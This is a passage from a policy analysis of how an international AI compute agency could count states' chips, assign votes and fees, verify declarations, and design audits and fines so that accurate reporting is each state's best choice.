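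The IAEA's Board responded to the Iraqi and North Korean cases in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their inspection agreements. States that adopt it must declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice and take swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium.

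A state hiding a programme now has to keep it consistent with many more declarations. For example, if the state reports that a factory made 1,000 centrifuges, inspectors can ask where they all went. The agency can then conclude that it has found no sign of undeclared material anywhere in the country, which is a stronger finding than that all the declared material is accounted for. But in the early 2020s it reached that conclusion for only slightly more than half of the states with a protocol in force, partly because the evaluation takes years.

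The protocol is voluntary, and accepting it has little effect on whether a state wins a seat. Argentina and Brazil have both held designated seats, and neither had accepted the protocol by 2025.

### Disputes still open in 2026

In 2002 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify whether North Korea's 1992 declaration was complete and correct, and it never settled the question. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. An exact figure for the plutonium it had separated by 1992 would now matter mainly to historians and to anyone verifying a future disarmament agreement.

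In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites, mostly before 2004, and in June the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israeli and American air strikes that month ended the agency's access to the main enrichment sites. The agency could no longer verify Iran's declared stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The Board demanded an account of the uranium in November 2025, and the dispute was still unresolved when war broke out again at the end of February 2026.

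Syria shows how long a chemical declaration can remain incomplete. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients in 2013, and other countries destroyed most of them under OPCW supervision. OPCW specialists then spent more than ten years asking about gaps in the declaration. The government fell in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been part of the chemical weapons programme. Inspectors could start checking them mainly because the new government had no reason to protect its predecessor's secrets and let them in.

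### Has a state over-declared to win a seat?

No public case of a state exaggerating its industry is known in either organisation. Mayhew's history of the IAEA Board describes many arguments over regions and criteria, but no accusation that a state had exaggerated its nuclear industry.

Governments value the seats. Iran International reported that Iran's foreign minister telephoned his counterparts in six countries with seats before the IAEA Board voted on censuring Iran in November 2024. The Board still adopted the resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. Burkina Faso, one of the six, voted against it, but might have done so anyway.

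But neither organisation offers much reward for over-declaring. The OPCW bases its industrial seats on other data, and the IAEA has no formula that gives a state a seat for its reactors. A false claim to have a reactor would also be easy to disprove, since the reactor would supply no electricity.

A state that over-declares its nuclear material risks looking as if it has hidden some. If it declared 20 kg of plutonium but had only 12, inspectors would find 8 kg missing, which the agency counts as enough for a bomb. They would have to treat the shortfall as a possible theft or secret weapons programme, and the state could clear itself only by admitting that its declaration was false. An agency that inspected data centres might similarly suspect a state of smuggling out any declared chips that inspectors could not find.

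The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence about what states would do if one declaration set both seats and inspections. States may have stayed honest because exaggeration offered little and risked a lot, not because opposing incentives balanced each other. Some exaggeration may also have gone unnoticed, since the OPCW does not audit the published figures behind its industrial seats and regional groups choose their candidates mostly in private.

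## How compute could be misreported, and by whom

Compute has no agreed measure, whereas plutonium can be measured by weight. A state could report every chip truthfully and still choose among several reasonable ways of counting its compute, and the highest result could be many times the lowest.

### Chips, operations or electricity

The simplest way to measure compute is to count chips, but some chips are much faster than others. Google's seventh-generation AI chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch also estimates that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10 per cent of their computing power, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. If votes were based on the number of chips rather than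 their computing power, China's share could nearly double.

To count operations, an agency has to choose a precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each value. Most AI chips work faster with fewer bits. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice its speed at 16. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues measures H100-equivalents at 16 bits, while Epoch uses 8. For many recent chips, the count is the same either way because their speed also doubles at 8 bits. But suppose a state has a million older chips that perform 500 trillion operations per second at either precision. They would count as about 505,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits and 253,000 at 8, so the state would prefer the 16-bit count for its votes and the 8-bit count for its fees.

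Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the values in part of a calculation because they are zero. This is usually twice the "dense" speed that Epoch uses, so a state that copied the sparse figure from a brochure could double the compute it declares.

US export rules reduce the effect of numerical precision on a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8-bit or 16-bit precision. If a chip's scores differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

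Outsiders can observe electricity use more easily, but a data centre's total consumption is roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, because servers, networks and cooling use the rest. A state with a centre of 100,000 H100s, rated at 700 watts each, could declare 70 megawatts by counting only the chips or about 140 by counting the whole site. Allocating votes by electricity use would also favour states with inefficient chips.

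### Planned, delivered and working chips

An agency would also have to decide when a chip starts to count. The United Arab Emirates is planning an AI campus near Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. Only 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The campus's planned capacity is up to 25 times the capacity due to be online at the end of that year.

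In an August interview in Khaleej Times, an executive of Khazna, the company building the site, said it would hand over capacity to customers on schedule (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October, The National still found it unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

Chips can take weeks or months to start working after delivery. The date of the count also matters, because holdings grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a state's stock grew at that rate, a figure three months old would be about 20 per cent too low.

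Many installed chips are also idle. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates China's compute from the work its AI systems do. It adds up workloads such as chatbots, video generation and training, and concludes that they need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that about 20 per cent of the country's chips are in use at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. The article calls this assumption contested; 10 per cent would give 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million. If an agency asked for "operational" chips without defining the word, a state in this position could defend a figure of 558,000, 2.8 million or almost anything in between.

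Chips damaged in war further complicate declarations. Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. An attack on a data centre could also reduce the host state's votes, unless broken chips still counted, as they do in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### One data centre, three possible owners of the votes

Chips in one country often belong to a company from another, which may rent them to a user in a third. Even within one country, the owner and user are often different companies. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

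Suppose that in the earlier model of four states, the United States holds 50 units at home, two other states hold 30 and 15, and a Gulf state holds 5. An American company owns another 10 units in a data centre in the Gulf state and rents them all to a developer from the state with 15. The state with 30 units has no connection to the centre. The table shows each state's votes under different rules.

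| How the 10 units count | United States | Uninvolved state | Developer's state | Gulf state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 45.5% | 27.3% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| By ownership | 54.5% | 27.3% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| By use | 45.5% | 27.3% | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| All three states declare them | 46.2% | 23.1% | 19.2% | 11.5% |
| Nobody declares them | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |

Counting compute by location gives the Gulf state an extra 9.1 percentage points of the vote. If the members again split a $100 million budget in proportion to their votes, that adds $9.1 million to its bill. Counting by ownership gives the United States a majority of the votes on its own.

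Each of the three states could claim the chips in good faith. The chips are on the Gulf state's land and use its electricity, an American company owns them, and the developer decides what they compute. If these states cared more about gaining votes than avoiding obligations, all three might declare the chips, and the agency would count 130 units when only 110 exist. If they cared more about avoiding obligations, perhaps none would declare them, and the agency would count only 100.

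The outcome would be worse if states could use one definition for votes and another for fees, because all three could claim the chips for votes and omit them for fees. The uninvolved state's vote share would fall from 27.3 to 23.1 per cent, and its bill would rise from $27.3 million to $30 million.

The agency could prevent this by assigning chips only by ownership, use or location, but each rule has drawbacks. Ownership is unclear in joint ventures, and Epoch's database attributes some jointly owned chips to a single company. Use can change quickly. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If votes followed use, cancelling such a lease would take votes from China and give them to the next tenant's country. Location is the most stable and the easiest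 for inspectors to check, but it would give the Gulf state votes for chips whose use it may not control. Companies could also shift votes between countries by choosing where to build data centers.

US export controls use all three connections. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed in May that sales to a company whose ultimate parent is in China need a licence wherever the company operates. A rule that took effect in November also covers location and use. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates unless every entity involved is preapproved, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. They also need one if a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of compute. Even chips already installed can need a new authorisation when their user changes, according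 to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

A government can impose duties on everyone connected with a chip without having to divide a fixed total among them. Vote shares, however, must add up to 100 per cent, so if an agency gives three states full credit for the same chips, every other state's share falls.

### How well outsiders can count

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute range from about 5 to 15 per cent, partly because they count different things. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in large AI clusters in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. But their dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. China's share in the dataset also rose to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 before falling, and the researchers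 could not tell whether this was real or a result of missing data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's data as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Epoch has since made estimates that do not depend on finding every cluster. It estimates chip sales mainly from manufacturers' revenue and assigns the chips to owners using company statements, analysts' figures and press reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately uses customs and production records to estimate where chips ended up.

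| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Known large clusters in the country | About 15% |
| Epoch, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggling | Just over 5% |
| Epoch, since 2022 | Chips that reached the country or that it made | About 10% |

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. China had acquired roughly another 1.2 million legally or from its own factories. Its total could therefore have been about 1.5 to 2.8 million, or 7 to 12 per cent of the world's compute. An agency could use this estimate to reject a Chinese declaration of 500,000 or 5 million, but not to tell whether a declaration of 2 million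 was 10 per cent too high. In the four-state model, an error of one unit in 30 was enough to change who held a majority.

Some estimates of China's compute disagree less than they appear to. Another ChinaTalk analyst counted chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign compute, and estimated a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In April 2026, ChinaTalk thought rented compute made up more than a third of China's total. Without it, the 2.7 million would fall below 1.8 million, close to the 1.9 million that follows from Epoch's median. But the rented share is uncertain. By November, ChinaTalk had used a new model and lowered its estimate of the share to about a fifth, although capacity at the Southeast Asian sites with likely Chinese tenants had grown since January.

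Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal chips that one of them has left out. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Two countries' records can also differ for innocent reasons, for instance if the importer records where goods were made and the exporter records where it sent them.

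Analysts can use satellite images of a site's buildings, substations and cooling equipment to estimate its electricity use, but they cannot see which chips are inside. A 1-gigawatt site might have 500 megawatts of chips. If these were all H100s, there would be about 714,000 of them. If they were newer chips that each used 1,200 watts and did 2.5 times as much work as an H100, the site would have the equivalent of about 1.04 million H100s. Epoch publishes estimates for many large data centres, but these cover only a minority of the world's AI compute.

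Visiting a site gives a better count. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a press investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have been in storage or in another country, and allegations that they went to China remain unproven. A host country that declared every imported chip could over-declare by more than half without knowing it.

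### What treaty inspectors could add

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), proposes that inspectors check both that declared compute is used as its operator claims and that nobody is using large amounts of undeclared compute. To find undeclared compute, inspectors must account for the use of known data centres and look for hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of checks: security features in chips, devices that monitor data traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify an agreement on its own, and using several would limit the damage if one failed. Governments could start soonest with whistleblower programmes and interviews, but the results would depend on how many people knew about a violation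 and how loyal they were. States could probably get around the checks on and near the chips until researchers made much more progress. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six.

These proposals address a harder problem than counting chips, because inspectors must also find out what the chips compute without learning company or military secrets. An agency would not need most of the proposed technology if votes depended on where chips are located. If votes depended on who uses them, the agency would have to know who ran each large job, and it could not rely on the computer logs until the technical checks improved.

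Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious work. They think one state can learn in broad terms what another is investing in compute and power without the other's cooperation, but cannot reliably learn what the other's chips are doing. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, an agency that inspected only large data centres would miss compute that mattered.

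In the Gulf example, the serial numbers in Scher and colleagues' proposed register would let the agency see that three states had declared the same chip. The agency could also compare the register with manufacturers' sales records to find chips that no state had declared. It would still need a rule to decide which state should declare them.

### Reports without votes, and national totals

Several existing rules require companies to report compute but give them no votes. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^25 operations. The law presumes that such a model poses systemic risks, so the company must also evaluate it and report serious incidents. The company therefore has a reason to report a total below the threshold and little reason to exaggerate. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within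 a margin of 30 per cent, so a company that had used 1.2 × 10^25 operations could estimate 0.95 × 10^25 and stay within the margin.

A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. The order set no numerical precision for these operations, so the cluster threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or half as many at 8-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

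Under a US rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, applicants for certain chip export licences must list remote users who are in China, Russia and six other places, or whose parent companies are based there. The November rule sets its limit for access by such users at 12 million points on the US scale that multiplies speed by bits, or roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it just by spreading one customer's work over several.

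The November rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees. DayOne, which operates two large data centres in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk identifies this company as probably ByteDance. Such a customer would have reason to classify as much of its work as possible as recommendation. The declared number of chips could be correct even if their declared purpose was doubtful.

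When a government publishes a national total voluntarily, it usually takes on no obligations and may want the figure to be high. China set a target of more than 300 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) of computing power by 2025, with 35 per cent of it for AI. Officials reported 90 exaflops for AI at the end of 2024 and 788 in mid-2025. Most of the increase probably came from a switch to counting 16-bit operations, which AI chips perform many times faster than the 32-bit operations counted before. New chips cannot plausibly explain such an increase in six months.

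At 16 bits, 788 exaflops would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents. That is plausible given that China had legally acquired or domestically produced roughly 1.2 million by the end of 2025, judging by Epoch's figures. The official total may therefore have been fairly accurate, even though it seemed to grow almost ninefold. An agency that accepted both official totals without checking the unit could have multiplied China's votes by mistake.

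### Which way different states might lean

No state has made a compute declaration that set its votes, so the likely behaviour of each type of state is inferred from its incentives.

A leading state such as the United States would probably lean towards under-declaring. It has received about 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so it would already have a majority if votes followed compute. It would gain more from lower fees, and from keeping inspectors away from chips that its military and intelligence agencies use, than from extra votes. If decisions needed three-quarters of the votes, however, it would have a reason to over-declare, because 3 more percentage points would let it pass them alone. If each member's votes were capped at 40 per cent of the total, as in the coffee agreements, it could leave out many chips without losing a vote. It might also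 want rivals to see that it was far ahead, to deter them from competing or attacking, but its companies already advertise their largest data centres.

A rival under export controls, such as China, has a reason to hide smuggled chips. If it declared them with serial numbers, the United States could trace the sellers and close the routes. Leaving them out would reduce China's share of world compute from about 8.5 to 5.6 per cent, based on Epoch's median. China might accept that loss to protect its supply, especially if it doubted it could win important votes anyway. The incentives are less clear for chips made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Declaring more of them would bring prestige and suggest that the controls had failed, while declaring fewer might make Washington less likely to tighten the controls. Chinese officials could also argue for counting chips rather than operations, which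 would raise China's share without a false declaration.

A state that hosts foreign data centres would want votes to depend on where compute is located, but would prefer the owners to pay the fees. It might also want planned capacity to count. But accurate reporting could upset its customers or suppliers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such records would help Malaysia declare its compute, and could also reveal chips that had left the country.

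A detailed register could be dangerous for the Emirates. An Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April 2026. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the government is now replacing the single campus with smaller, fortified sites. The government might withhold their locations from an agency for fear of leaks, even if it wanted votes for every chip. If the agency inspected only sites above a certain size, splitting the campus could also look like an attempt to avoid inspection.

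A state with little compute would have the strongest reason to over-declare for votes. In the four-state model, the state with 5 units did best by declaring 42.8. In practice, a small country could hardly invent that many data centres without outsiders noticing. It would be more likely to choose a generous definition, such as one that counts foreign-owned chips on its territory or compute its companies rent abroad. If the agency gave cheap computing time to its poorest members, the same government might leave both out. Like many coffee exporters, it might also send no figure, in its case because it has never asked its companies what they rent.

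## Which rules make an accurate declaration the best choice

Even if an agency settled which chips count and which state declares them, governments would report whatever figure served them best. A rule is truthful if a state does best by declaring what it really has, however much that is. To find such a rule, an agency can ask whether a state's gains and losses depend on its true holdings or only on its declaration, whether the rule discourages both over-declaring and under-declaring, and what the agency itself must know to apply it.

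| Rule | Depends on true holdings? | What it discourages | What the agency must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees matched to the value of votes | No | Both, but only at exactly the right fee | What votes are worth to each state |
| Bands | No | Small misreports far from an edge | Only the declarations |
| Square-root weights | No | Over-declaring, in part | Only the declarations |
| Multi-year averages | No | Lies timed for one decision | Earlier declarations |
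| Separate data for votes and obligations | No | Over-declaring compute | A second reliable figure |
| Fines after audits | Yes | Both | What audited states hold, and the most that votes could be worth |
| Votes only for inspected compute | Yes | Over-declaring | Which chips are at the sites shown |
| Outside estimates as a default | Partly | Silence and very large lies | A plausible range for each state |
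| Sellers' records | Yes | Under-declaring | Sales, resales and scrapped chips |
| Challenges by rivals | Yes | Lies that cost the rivals something | Nothing until a rival complains |
| Suspension of votes | Yes, if it follows an audit | Modest over-declaring | Proof of a false declaration |

### Rules that change only what a number brings

Matching fees to the value of votes would not work, as the four-state model showed. The agency would have to know how much each state values its votes, and a state that paid exactly that amount would still have no reason to prefer an accurate declaration.

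Vote bands make small lies pointless for most states. Suppose members with fewer than 10 units get one vote, members with 10 to 39 get three, and members with 40 or more get six. The state with 30 units then has 3 of the 13 votes whether it declares 27, 30 or 33. But if it declares 40, it has 6 of 16, which raises its share from 23.1 to 37.5 per cent. Under proportional votes, the same lie would raise its share by only 6.4 percentage points. A state with 39 units could move up a band by declaring one extra unit, so declarations would cluster just above the band thresholds, much as some aid-dependent countries seem to under-report their income near the World Bank's loan threshold.

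Part of this problem comes from the jump in votes. In the contracts that Aguirre and Beitia describe, agents in a middle range may get identical terms, but the terms change gradually on either side of that range. An agency could copy this by giving the same number of votes to every member that declares between 20 and 40 units, and adding votes gradually above 40. A state with 39 units would then gain very little by declaring 41. It could still gain votes by declaring 80, because the rule doesn't take into account what the state actually holds.

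Square-root weights make a member's votes proportional to the square root of its declaration, so it has to declare four times as much to double them. The state with 30 units would have 29.4 per cent of the votes, and declaring 40 would add 3.1 points, compared with 6.4 if votes were proportional to the declaration itself. But allies could gain votes without lying. If the state with 50 units moved 10 of them to data centres in the state with 5, their combined share would rise from 49.9 to 52.2 per cent, giving them a majority.

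As with UN dues, averaging spreads the gain from a lie over several years but doesn't shrink it. If votes follow a three-year average and the state with 30 units declares 40 in one year only, its average rises to 33.3 and its share to 32.3 per cent. It keeps those 2.3 extra points for three years, slightly more in total than the 6.4 points it would have gained for one year without averaging. Averaging does help against a state that lies to win one particular decision, and it gives auditors time to find the error before the state has collected the full gain.

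Using separate data to set votes and obligations can remove one of the two incentives to misdeclare compute, as under the chemical weapons treaty. If votes depended on national income and only obligations on compute, states would have no reason to over-declare their compute but would still want to under-declare it.

### Fining the gap between the declaration and the truth

A fine can depend on a state's true holdings. Suppose the agency audits each member with probability p each year and fines it k for every unit it over-declares or under-declares. Each false unit then costs the state pk on average. Suppose also that one state holds 30 of the 100 units, and the other three declare honestly. The states share a $100 million budget in proportion to their votes, so each percentage point of the vote costs a state $1 million.

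If the state values a point at $2 million, it nets $1 million for every point it gains. Over-declaring by x units raises its share from 30 per cent to (30 + x)/(100 + x), so its gain in millions of dollars is

70x / (100 + x)

Per false unit, this is 70/(100 + x). The figure is highest, at about $0.7 million, for the smallest lie. It falls as the lie grows because each false unit also increases the total by which the agency divides. An expected fine of $0.7 million per false unit is therefore enough to deter over-declarations of any size. If the agency audits one year in five, pk = 0.7 gives a fine of k = $3.5 million per false unit.

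If the state values a point at only $0.5 million, it saves a net $0.5 million for every point it gives up. By hiding x units, it gains

35x / (100 − x)

Per hidden unit, this is 35/(100 − x), which rises from $0.35 million to $0.5 million when the state hides all 30 units. Each hidden unit makes the total smaller, so the next one reduces the state's share by more. A fine that deters small omissions can therefore fail to deter large ones, as the table shows.

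| Units hidden | Gain from hiding them | Expected fine at $0.4m a unit | Expected fine at $0.5m a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.35m | $0.4m | $0.5m |
| 10 | $3.9m | $4.0m | $5.0m |
| 20 | $8.75m | $8.0m | $10.0m |
| 30 | $15.0m | $12.0m | $15.0m |

If the expected fine is $0.4 million per hidden unit, the state would not hide 1 unit or 10, but it would gain $3 million by declaring nothing. To prevent this, the agency needs to raise the expected fine to at least $0.5 million. If it audits one year in five, the fine itself, k, must be at least $2.5 million per hidden unit.

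A single fine, unlike a single fee, can make an accurate declaration the best choice for every member. A state that puts no value on votes would save its whole bill by declaring nothing, and under honest declarations that bill is $1 million per unit for a state of any size. A state that values a point at $2 million gains less than $1 million from the first unit it over-declares, even if it is the smallest member. An expected fine of $1 million a unit, or k = $5 million, would therefore keep all four states honest at any valuation from zero to $2 million. The agency would need to know only the highest value that any state could place on a vote.

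If votes and bills were both based on the square root of declared compute, the expected fine needed to deter over-declaring at $2 million a point would halve, from $0.7 million to $0.35 million. The fine needed to stop a state from declaring nothing at $0.5 million a point would barely change, falling from $0.50 million to $0.49 million.

This assumes that an audit reveals a state's exact holdings. An audited state has to produce every chip it claimed, but auditors may miss chips it has hidden. If they find only a quarter of hidden units, the fine against under-declaring has to quadruple, from $2.5 million to $10 million a unit.

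Auditors also make mistakes, so an agency would probably allow a tolerance. Without one, a miscount of 3 units would cost an honest state $10.5 million at k = $3.5 million. But with a 10 per cent tolerance, the state with 30 units could declare 33 and gain two percentage points of the vote without penalty, for a net benefit of about $2 million. If all four states over-declared by 10 per cent, their shares would not change. If the largest state under-declared by 10 per cent while the other three over-declared by 10 per cent, its share would fall from 50 to 45 per cent, with all four declarations still within the tolerance.

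### Deciding whom to check

Economists have studied when a check is worth its cost. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered two parties who want to share a risk. One knows its own income, and the other can learn it only through a costly check that never errs. Without a check, the payment between them must be a fixed sum, because the informed party would otherwise claim whichever income made it pay least. Townsend found that, if the parties decide in advance exactly when to check, the best contract checks only low incomes. Company debt works this way. The company pays its lenders a fixed amount, and outsiders examine its books only if it says it can't pay.

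An agency could use this idea for fees. Each member would pay a flat $30 million unless it asked for an audit. An audited member would instead pay $1 million for each unit it proved to have, plus $3 million for the audit. A state with 28 units would pay $31 million after an audit, so it wouldn't ask for one. A state with 26 would pay $29 million, so it would ask. The agency would audit only states with fewer than 27 units and would learn only that the others had at least 27.

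If a declaration sets only a state's obligations, every state wants to claim too little compute, and the agency needs to check only low declarations. If it also sets votes, some states want to claim too much, so the agency has to check high declarations as well. If votes and obligations were based on separate data, the agency could go back to checking only low declarations.

Townsend also showed that random checks can be cheaper than checking every time. They can be extremely rare if the punishment for lying can be made severe enough. In the calculation of fines, an agency that audited a state only one year in a hundred could deter over-declaring by charging $70 million for each false unit. Few governments would agree to such a fine, and the agency might never collect it.

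*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) derives a simple rule for awarding a single seat that candidates cannot pay for. The organiser picks a favoured candidate and a threshold. Each candidate reports how valuable it would be to choose them, and the organiser subtracts the cost of checking that report to get a net value. If nobody else's net value reaches the threshold, the favoured candidate gets the seat without a check. Otherwise the organiser checks the candidate with the highest net value and gives them the seat only if their report is true.

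Suppose an agency wants its last council seat to go to a state with a lot of compute, checking a state costs the equivalent of 2 units, and the threshold is 20. If the favoured state's only rivals claim 21 and 15 units, their claims minus the checking cost are 19 and 13. Both are below the threshold, so the favoured state gets the seat unchecked. If one rival claims 30, its net figure is 28, and the agency has to check somebody. A state that is expensive to check is more likely to be the favoured one, so the agency might have to favour the most secretive state.

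Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that every candidate wants the prize, that candidates' values are independent, and that a check is perfect and places no burden on the candidate. A compute agency could not fully satisfy any of these assumptions. A government might refuse a seat that came with inspections, and an inspection could expose its secrets.

An organiser can also check only the claims that change the outcome. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, showed that the best rule does this when a group decides for or against a new policy and each participant has private information about its merits. Under that rule, participants can either vote, which counts for a default amount, or make a specific claim, which counts for more after a deduction for the cost of checking it.

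An agency could borrow this procedure for voting weights, although Erlanson and Kleiner's claims concern the merits of a policy. Suppose each state has a default weight of 5, and a specific claim counts for 2 units less than the amount claimed. The state with 30 units claims 30 and supports a proposal, and the state with 5 supports it with its default weight. The state with 15 claims 15 and opposes it, while the largest abstains. The claim of 30 turns a defeat by 13 to 10 into a win by 33 to 13, so inspectors must check it before the decision takes effect. They can ignore the claim of 15, because the proposal would pass with or without it. If the largest state supported the proposal with its default weight, the proposal would pass by 15 to 13 without the claim of 30, and inspectors would not need to check any claim. The procedure reduces the number of inspections but does not stop a state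 from hiding compute to avoid fees, because such a state would be content with the default weight.

### Votes only for compute that inspectors have counted

An agency could also refuse to count a chip towards votes until inspectors had seen it. To get votes for 40 units, the state with 30 would have to buy 10 more or borrow them for the inspection. Inspectors could record serial numbers to stop two states from showing the same chips. A rich state could still gain influence by buying chips, but its declaration would be true.

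False claims then fail, so a state can misreport only by hiding compute. A state that values a percentage point of votes at $2 million would lose about $0.7 million net by hiding its first unit, and more by hiding others. A state that values a point at $0.5 million would still gain $15 million net by hiding all its compute from inspectors. Losing votes therefore deters concealment only if the votes are worth more to a state than the obligations that come with them would cost it.

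Economists call this partial verification, because the truth limits which lies an agent can tell. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when a principal here can consider only truthful rules without missing a better one. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, restate their condition that an agent able to pass for a second agent must also be able to make any claim the second could make. Inspected compute meets this condition. For example, a state with 30 units can show 20, a state with 20 can show 10, and the state with 30 can also show 10.

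A tolerance violates the condition. If states can over-declare by up to 10 per cent, a state with 30 units can claim 33 and a state with 33 can claim 36.3, but the state with 30 cannot claim 36.3. Suppose an agency wants to give a council seat to every state with at least 33 units. If it requires a declaration of 33, states with 30 will over-declare and get seats. If it requires 36.3, only states with 33 or more can declare enough. The seats then go to the right states, but a state with exactly 33 units has to over-declare to get one.

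The agency would therefore have to choose between accurate declarations and correct seats. Finding the best rule in such cases is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves this even for problems with only two possible outcomes and agents who all want the same one.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers describe every truthful rule for a case similar to inspected compute. Someone must choose one of several projects and relies on an agent who knows how profitable they are but has favourites. The agent can hide evidence but cannot fake it, just as a hiring committee can leave out a candidate's certificates, and no payments are possible. A rule is truthful only if the agent gets its favourite project from a list of options and proving more profit never removes a project from that list.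 With two projects, the best rule always keeps one available and adds the other once its proven profit reaches a cutoff.

For an agency, such a rule might offer two packages. The basic one would bring one vote and no obligations. The full one, open to members that had shown at least 10 units, would bring votes in proportion to compute, with fees and limits attached. No state would lose by showing all its chips, because it could still choose the basic package. But a state that cared little for votes would choose the basic package however much compute it had, so the agency could not use its accurate register to impose obligations on a state that didn't want them.

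### Estimates, sales records, challenges and suspensions

An agency that wants to impose duties needs evidence that does not depend on a state's cooperation. Outside estimates can serve as a default for states that don't report, with the low end of the range setting votes and the high end setting fees. They can also limit how far reporting states can lie. If estimates for the state with 30 units run from 25 to 40, it can declare 40 without contradicting them, but not 100, and it can hide at most 5 units. At $0.5 million a point, the fine needed to deter it from hiding those 5 units is about $1.8 million per hidden unit, compared with $2.5 million if it could hide everything.

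Sellers' records can make hidden chips easier to find. If manufacturers report that a state's companies bought 40 units and the state shows inspectors only 30, the state has to account for the other 10. It could name a buyer abroad or prove that the chips were scrapped. Otherwise, the agency would charge it for them. Inspectors would not have to search the whole country for chips they had no reason to suspect existed. The coffee agreements used importers' certificates in a similar way. But the method misses smuggled chips, and it is weakest in countries whose own companies make the chips, because a government could press those companies to alter their records.

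Rivals may know more than the agency about a state's compute, so the rules could give members a right to demand an inspection. Whether they use it depends on how a false declaration affects them. If all members value a point of voting share at $2 million, the others together lose exactly what an over-declaring state gains, so they have reason to complain. If the others value a point at only $0.5 million, their smaller bills are worth more to them than the votes they lose, and they stay silent.

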